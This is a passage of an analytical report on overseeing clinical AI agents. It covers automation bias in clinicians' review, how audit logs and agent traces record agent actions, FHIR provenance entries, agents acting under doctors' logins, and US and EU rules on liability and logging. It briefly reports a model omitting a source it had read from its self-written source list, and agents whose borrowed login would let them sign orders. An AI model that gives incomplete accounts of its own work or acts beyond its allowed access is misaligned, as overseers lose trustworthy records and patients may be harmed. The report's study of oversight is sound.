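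Prescribing alerts provide the nearest clinical evidence. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, had 120 senior medical students prescribe for nine invented patients in a simulated system. Each case included one drug that the patient should not have. Students missed the error in 49.1 percent of cases without alerts and 8.3 percent with correct alerts. When the software failed to flag the error, they missed it in 77.8 percent of cases. The researchers had told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and to always check the built-in drug reference.

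By a rough calculation, such a tool reduces missed errors only if it catches more than about 41 percent of them. If it catches a share *q* of the errors, and students respond as they did in the experiment, they miss 8.3*q* + 77.8(1 − *q*) percent, compared with 49.1 percent without the tool. A judge that catches 85 percent would reduce missed errors to about 19 percent. But both of the methods that Fox's team developed for detecting left-out information catch less than 41 percent of omissions, so a clinician who checked less carefully when they flagged nothing might miss more omissions than she would without them.

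The real threshold could be lower. When the software missed an error, it raised a false alert about a safe drug in the same case, which may have convinced students they had found the problem. Doctors who know their patients may also rely less on the software than students do.

People can also become less attentive without appearing to work less. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students searched pictures of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and the others received boards that a robot had supposedly already inspected and marked. The robot missed five defects. Students who worked after it found 3.3 of them on average, compared with 4.2 for those who worked alone, although both groups examined almost all of each board. If clinicians behave the same way, a log of how long they kept an order open would not show the drop in attention.

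Giving the reviewer more information does not reliably make reviews more accurate. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports that people checking AI-generated answers accepted them more often when shown an explanation from a language model. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried an interface that set out an agent's assumptions and the requirements of its task. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

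A hospital could instead hide the checker's verdict until the clinician has made her own decision, then show her any disagreement. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) gives some support for this. It reports experiments in which pairs of people searched images for rare targets, much as radiologists read mammograms. Second inspectors who could see the first inspector's marks spent less time searching than the first inspectors. When the marks were hidden, there was no sign of reduced effort. In both arrangements, pairs found more targets than people working alone, so a second check can be worth having even if it makes someone less thorough. But hiding the verdict would lose most of the time a checker could save, since the clinician would have to review every order as if no software had looked at it.

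## Audit logs, legal duties and responsibility for approved errors

When a wrong order gets past both the clinician and the software, the hospital has to work out how it happened, and a court may have to decide who pays for the harm. Both will rely on records made at the time, mainly the audit log, which shows who or what opened, changed or approved which data, and when. Hospitals have long used these logs to catch employees who look at charts without good reason, but explaining an agent's mistake requires different information.

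### What the log contains and what it lacks

A typical audit log entry records the user, patient, time, workstation and action, such as viewing a result or signing an order. That is enough to show, for example, that someone opened a neighbour's chart.

For the woman on warfarin, the log might show that her doctor's account viewed the medication list at 14:01, created a draft antibiotic order at 14:02 and signed it at 14:06. These entries would be accurate but would not show why the doctor thought the antibiotic was safe. The agent's trace would help because it includes the search for active prescriptions and the drug checker's empty reply.

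| What an investigator needs | Ordinary audit log | Agent's trace |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction to the agent | No | Yes |
| The data the agent read | Usually only the part of the chart | The exact search and the response |
| The drug checker's reply | Not if the checker is outside the EHR | Yes |
| The version of the model | No | Only if the software adds it |
| What the doctor saw before signing | At most, which screen she opened | Only the agent's message |
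| How long she looked at it | An estimate from the times of her actions | No |

The trace ends when the agent finishes, before the doctor opens the order, so even the two records together contain little information about the approval itself. To fill that gap, the approval screen would need to record what it displayed, which links the doctor opened and how long the order was in view.

The hospital has to save the agent's trace during the run, because it cannot recreate the run later. In PhysicianBench, GPT-5.5 succeeded on some attempts and failed on others at many of the same tasks. By the time anyone investigates, the vendor may also have replaced the model, and staff may have corrected the chart.

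The responses in a trace are better evidence than the agent's closing message, because they came from other systems, whose logs can confirm them. If the agent reports a cardiology referral and the record server has no entry for one, the referral does not exist. If an order times out, the server's log can show whether it arrived.

Complete traces are full of patient data, so a hospital has to protect them as carefully as the chart. They are also large. At PhysicianBench's average of 27 tool calls per task, 1,000 tasks a day would add 27,000 requests and their responses to the logs each day. A hospital might reasonably keep every trace that led to an order and only a sample of those that led to a summary.

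### A sample entry in FHIR

FHIR already has two types of resource that could hold much of this information. An AuditEvent records what happened and when, who took part, which data it involved and whether it succeeded. A Provenance resource describes where an entry in the record came from, including who or what produced it, on whose behalf and from which sources.

Both resources use the word "agent" for any participant, human or software, so a developer can list the AI as a device, with its version, and the doctor as a practitioner. In plain words, the entries for the warfarin case might read as follows.

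| Resource | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Provenance for the order | The ordering agent, running model version 4.2, drafted this order at 14:02:10 on behalf of the patient's doctor. Sources: two active prescriptions, the allergy list and Monday's kidney result. |
| AuditEvent for the search | At 14:01:48 the ordering agent searched this patient's drug orders for those with the status "active". The search succeeded and returned two. |
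| AuditEvent for the signature | At 14:06:43 the doctor signed version 1 of the order. The screen had displayed the order and the agent's message for 12 seconds. She opened no linked documents. |

An investigator could see within a minute that the agent had searched only local prescriptions and that the clinic's letter was not among its sources.

FHIR has fields that can hold these facts but does not require anyone to fill them in. AuditEvent has a field for the text of a search and a general one for extra details, but no dedicated field for time on screen, so two vendors might record it differently or not at all. The list of sources should come from the software that ran the tool calls, because a model that writes its own list can leave out something it read, as Claude Opus 4.6 did when it omitted the telephone note from its summary of the adrenal case.

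### Agents under a clinician's login

If the agent works under the doctor's login, the log may not distinguish its actions from hers. Suppose the agent had opened the clinic's letter and overlooked the warfarin. The log would show that the doctor's account opened the letter a few minutes before she signed the order. She would appear to have read about the warfarin and ignored it, although she had never seen the letter.

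A shared login also gives the agent all of the doctor's permissions, which may include signing orders. A hospital that wants its agent only to stage orders would then depend on the agent's instructions to stop it from signing them.

In October 2026, Axios reported that 72 percent of health industry leaders said AI tools or agents were going into use without formal IT approval, which suggests that the practice is common (Bettelheim, 2026, *Health care's emerging risk*). The figure comes from a survey for Imprivata, which sells digital security software. One of its products gives AI agents their own identities and monitors what they do, so the company profits if hospitals worry about this problem.

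*Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the research firm Vanson Bourne questioned 250 American leaders responsible for identity security or AI strategy. The 72 percent is the share who said that unapproved deployment happened "at least occasionally", not the share of AI tools that lack approval. Brinsa, a consultant, points out that Imprivata's report omits the survey dates, the response rate and the questionnaire, and ends with a product pitch.

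The same survey asked how agents gain access to clinical systems. In 35 percent of organizations, agents used delegated clinical identity, meaning they acted with a clinician's access. Another 46 percent combined this with service accounts, which belong to software rather than a person, and 16 percent used service accounts alone. These figures total 97 percent, but only 28 percent of organizations had agents in production and another 44 percent were piloting them. If all the percentages refer to the same 250 organizations, about a quarter were describing agents they did not yet run.

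Even with delegation, a system can record that an agent acted and which doctor it acted for, as the sample Provenance entry does. The 35 percent figure is therefore not the share of hospitals that cannot tell their agents' actions from their doctors' actions.

A tool linked to a person's account can act when that person is absent, as happened in Ontario in September 2024. An Otter note-taker joined an online meeting of hospital physicians, transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to 65 people. According to Brinsa, it got in through the personal calendar of a physician who had left the hospital 15 months earlier but was still on the recurring invitation. An investigator who relied on the account name alone would have blamed a physician who was not at the meeting.

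The usual remedy is to give each agent its own identity with narrow permissions. Sean Kelly, Imprivata's chief medical officer, told Bettelheim that an agent's credentials should let it do one task for a limited time. Imprivata (2026) cites guidance from the HSCC, a health industry group, that hospitals should treat agents as a new category of insider and limit their access to the EHR. Imprivata has a commercial interest in this advice, but the attribution problem is real.

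### What logs have measured

Audit logs are useful for counting what people do with AI drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* used them to follow 75 health professionals in New York from October 2023 to August 2024. Use of the drafts was 19.4 percent overall and rose from 12 to 20 percent as the team refined the prompts. Replies went out 6.76 percent faster, although staff took slightly more steps in the inbox.

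The logs also revealed a burden that staff might not have reported. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80 percent that nobody answered. The 19.4 percent is presumably a share of the messages that got a reply, because the study calls it low, and as a share of all messages it would mean that nearly every reply used a draft. On that reading, 1,000 messages would produce 1,000 drafts and 200 replies, only about 39 of them based on a draft. The other 961 drafts would have taken up space on the screen and perhaps some of the reader's attention.

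None of this shows whether anyone checked the 39. Time measurements look more promising but are hard to interpret. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, 122 physicians at UC San Diego Health spent longer reading messages when they had AI drafts. Their reply time did not change, and their replies were longer. They may have spent the extra reading time checking the drafts carefully, or there may simply have been more text on the screen.

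Time on screen does not prove that a doctor read an order, because the software records clicks and open windows rather than attention. A doctor who opens an order, takes a two-minute phone call and then signs will appear to have reviewed it for two minutes. Another may sign in three seconds because she discussed the drug with the patient and a pharmacist an hour earlier. The circuit-board experiment also showed that people can look at something without checking it.

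Audit logs are better at showing that a review did not happen than that it did. If a doctor's account never opened a clinic's letter, she did not read it in the EHR. If she signed a 600-word discharge summary eight seconds after it first appeared, she did not read all of it before signing, since that would take about two and a half minutes at 240 words a minute. Twenty potassium orders with the same signing time were almost certainly approved as a batch.

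A hospital could search its logs for approvals given without review. The log studies described here measured use, time and turnaround, but none looked for such approvals, so it is not known how common they are. The hospital would first need to validate the search, for example by planting errors to see whether clinicians who sign quickly, or without opening the sources, miss more of them. Doctors who learn that the hospital times their reviews may also start leaving orders open while they do something else.

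The search would also depend on the agent and the doctor having separate identities in the audit log, because when an agent opens letters under the doctor's name, letters the doctor has not reviewed appear to have been reviewed.

### What American law requires

The Security Rule under HIPAA, the main American law on health privacy, requires hospitals to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient information. It also requires them to review those records regularly and to give each user a unique name or number. The rule does not list what a log entry must contain, so a hospital could comply without saving the agent's instruction, its trace or what the doctor's screen showed.

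A login shared by a doctor and an AI agent may conflict with the requirement for unique user identification. But the rule defines a user as a person or entity with authorized access, so a hospital might argue that software acting for the doctor is not a separate user.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that in 2016 Congress exempted decision-support software that meets four criteria from device regulation. The fourth criterion bears most directly on human approval. According to Haynes Boone's *A new era for clinical decision support software*, it requires that the software be intended to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations.

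The FDA's current interpretation is in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January to replace a version from three weeks earlier. AGG's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* notes that the guidance warns of automation bias, especially when time is short. According to the National Law Review, the FDA will consider both time pressure and the level of automation when it judges whether independent review is possible. But Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still has not defined a "time-critical" decision, and that the guidance does not address AI.

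This test covers what the software is for and what it makes possible, not what clinicians do. A vendor could pass by displaying its sources beside each recommendation, even if the logs later showed that hardly anyone opened them. The electrocardiogram study suggests that displaying sources may not be enough, because clinicians accepted false readings with the tracing probably in front of them.

The exemption also covers only software that supports or makes recommendations. An agent that executes an order does more than that, so it would be hard to fit within the exemption. A staged order is closer to a recommendation, but the claim that the clinician is not relying on the agent weakens as the order becomes more complete and the review becomes shorter.

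The FDA is considering rules better suited to such systems, and in August it published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* describes a proposed risk scale based on a device's autonomy and the harm its errors could cause. The scale runs from providing information, such as a risk score, to taking actions, such as prescribing a drug or starting a set of clinical orders. The agency is also considering whether to model evaluation on how hospitals credential physicians, and whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This monitoring would need much better records of agents' errors than ordinary audit logs provide.

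Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* stresses that the paper imposes no new requirements. Comments closed on 19 October. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year.

### Less information about the AI, but the same audit log

Another federal office, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), sets the criteria for certifying EHR software. Certification is voluntary, but providers need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments. In December 2025 ONC proposed removing 34 of its 60 criteria, including all 13 on privacy and security, and dropping its transparency requirements for AI.

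ONC has since finalized a narrower version of that proposal. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that ONC published the rule on 28 October 2026, effective 28 December, and removed only 14 criteria.

| Requirement | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Information about AI tools ("model cards") | Developers must provide it | Removed |
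| Risk management for predictive tools | Developers must carry it out | Removed |
| Usability | Developers test the software with users and report the results | Developers attest to their design process |
| Privacy and security, including audit logs | Certified software must meet the criteria | Kept |

The model cards gave details of a tool's intended use, known risks, training data and validation, and the California Attorney General (2026) said they worked "like a nutrition label". TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep both the cards and the security criteria. ONC kept only the security criteria.

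ONC removed the cards partly because few clinicians looked at them, plausibly because a doctor with 60 orders to sign has no time to read about training data. But low use by doctors is a weak reason to withhold the information from everyone. The hospital committee that buys the tool could still need it, as could an investigator checking whether the vendor had tested the tool on patients like the one in the case.

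Usability affects approval more directly. Raj Ratwani, a safety researcher at MedStar Health, told HealthDay (2026) that a doctor ordering Tylenol may face a confusing list of 30 versions. An approval screen can be just as confusing, and developers no longer have to report tests that might reveal the problem.

Hospitals can still ask for this information in their contracts. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) predicts that many removed capabilities will depend on contracts and the market, and advises providers to review their agreements. A hospital buying an agent could require the vendor to save traces, record the model's version and give notice before changing it. A large hospital system will find these terms easier to negotiate than a rural clinic will.

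The need for such terms may grow. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) sets out a plan for future FHIR interfaces to "move beyond read-only interactions", which would give outside agents more ways to change the record. The rule also mentions MCP as one of the newer standards that could work alongside FHIR. ONC also proposed to clarify that autonomous AI can "access" and "use" health information under its data-sharing rules but left this out of the final rule, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). The existing data-sharing rules still apply when software makes the request.

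### Articles 12 and 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act explicitly addresses logging and automation bias, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. An agent would usually count as high-risk if it were a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that companies and users can identify risks and monitor how the system works. Related articles require providers and users to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition from a distance, Article 12 also requires the log to identify the people who verified each result. It has no equivalent requirement for medicine, so a hospital agent's log might comply without showing who checked an order or what they saw.

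Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organizations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

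Awareness alone may not prevent errors, since the physicians in the Pakistani trial scored lower with flawed advice despite their training. The requirement for authority and support could matter more, because a hospital that gives a doctor 20 seconds to review each order has arguably not supported her oversight. The Act does not say how much time is enough or require anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch.

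These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### Whether the approving clinician should be liable

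None of these rules determines who pays when a signed order harms a patient. In the United States, a patient who sues a doctor generally must show that the doctor was less careful than a competent colleague would have been, and that this caused the harm. The hospital may also be liable for its employee's negligence. Bettelheim expects that providers could face major lawsuits if an agent contributes to a bad outcome.

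There is a good case for holding the clinician responsible. She has the authority to refuse the order, she may know the patient, and the pharmacist takes her signature to mean that a prescriber intended it. Doctors already answer for orders they sign from a colleague's draft or a standard template. If an agent's draft were an exception, the hospital, the record vendor and the model's developer could each blame the others, and an injured patient might get no compensation. Liability also gives clinicians a reason to check drafts and to reject tools that make checking too hard.

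It is less clear that the threat of a lawsuit makes people catch more errors. The resident, the pharmacist and the nurse in San Francisco were all professionally accountable for their actions, but the boy still received 38½ tablets. None of the experiments on automation bias tested whether liability changes how often clinicians accept wrong advice.

Volume makes the problem worse. A doctor who signs 60 staged orders a day, 240 days a year, signs 14,400 a year. If 5 percent of them start out wrong and she catches 30 percent of those, she signs 504 wrong orders a year. If she catches 90 percent, a far higher share than the physicians in Biro's simulation caught, she still signs 72. Most would do no serious harm, but she cannot avoid the rest by being a little more careful. She could check every order from scratch, but then the agent would save her no time.

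The legal standard may also protect a doctor who approves a faulty draft, leaving the patient worse off. For each faulty draft in Biro's simulation, most of the physicians missed the error. A doctor who missed the same error could argue that most competent colleagues would have missed it too. A court could reject this argument, because a whole profession can be careless. If the court accepted it, the patient would have to seek compensation from the hospital or the vendor instead.

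The clinician may also lack the information needed to catch the error. She did not decide which records the agent searches or how many orders she receives, and she cannot inspect the model. The American College of Physicians warned ONC that a lack of clarity about AI tools could "increase liability expense", according to HealthDay. ONC removed the model cards anyway, while doctors remained responsible for what they sign. The FDA's fourth criterion may also let a vendor keep its product outside device regulation by claiming that a clinician can independently review each recommendation, a claim the vendor may later use to blame the clinician.

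A fairer rule would base responsibility on who could most easily have prevented the error. When the draft reply missed a child's ketoacidosis, the signs were in the message in front of the physician, so she should bear much of the responsibility. In the warfarin case, the hospital or vendor had set up a search that ignored outside letters, and changing it would protect every later patient. If an agent repeats an order after a timeout, the fault lies mainly with the software that let it retry without checking. A physician in Utah who only wrote the protocol for a refill can be held responsible for the protocol, but hardly for a detail of a case she never saw.

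Courts could apply such a rule only if they knew what was on the screen. If the log contained only the doctor's name and the time, she would struggle to prove that the letter was missing from the screen.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive gives patients some help with evidence. It treats software as a product and covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. If a court orders a company to disclose relevant evidence and the company fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. But the duty extends only to evidence the company has, so a vendor that never saved its agent's traces has none to disclose. The AI Act's logging requirement would close much of that gap, but it does not apply to medical devices until August 2028.
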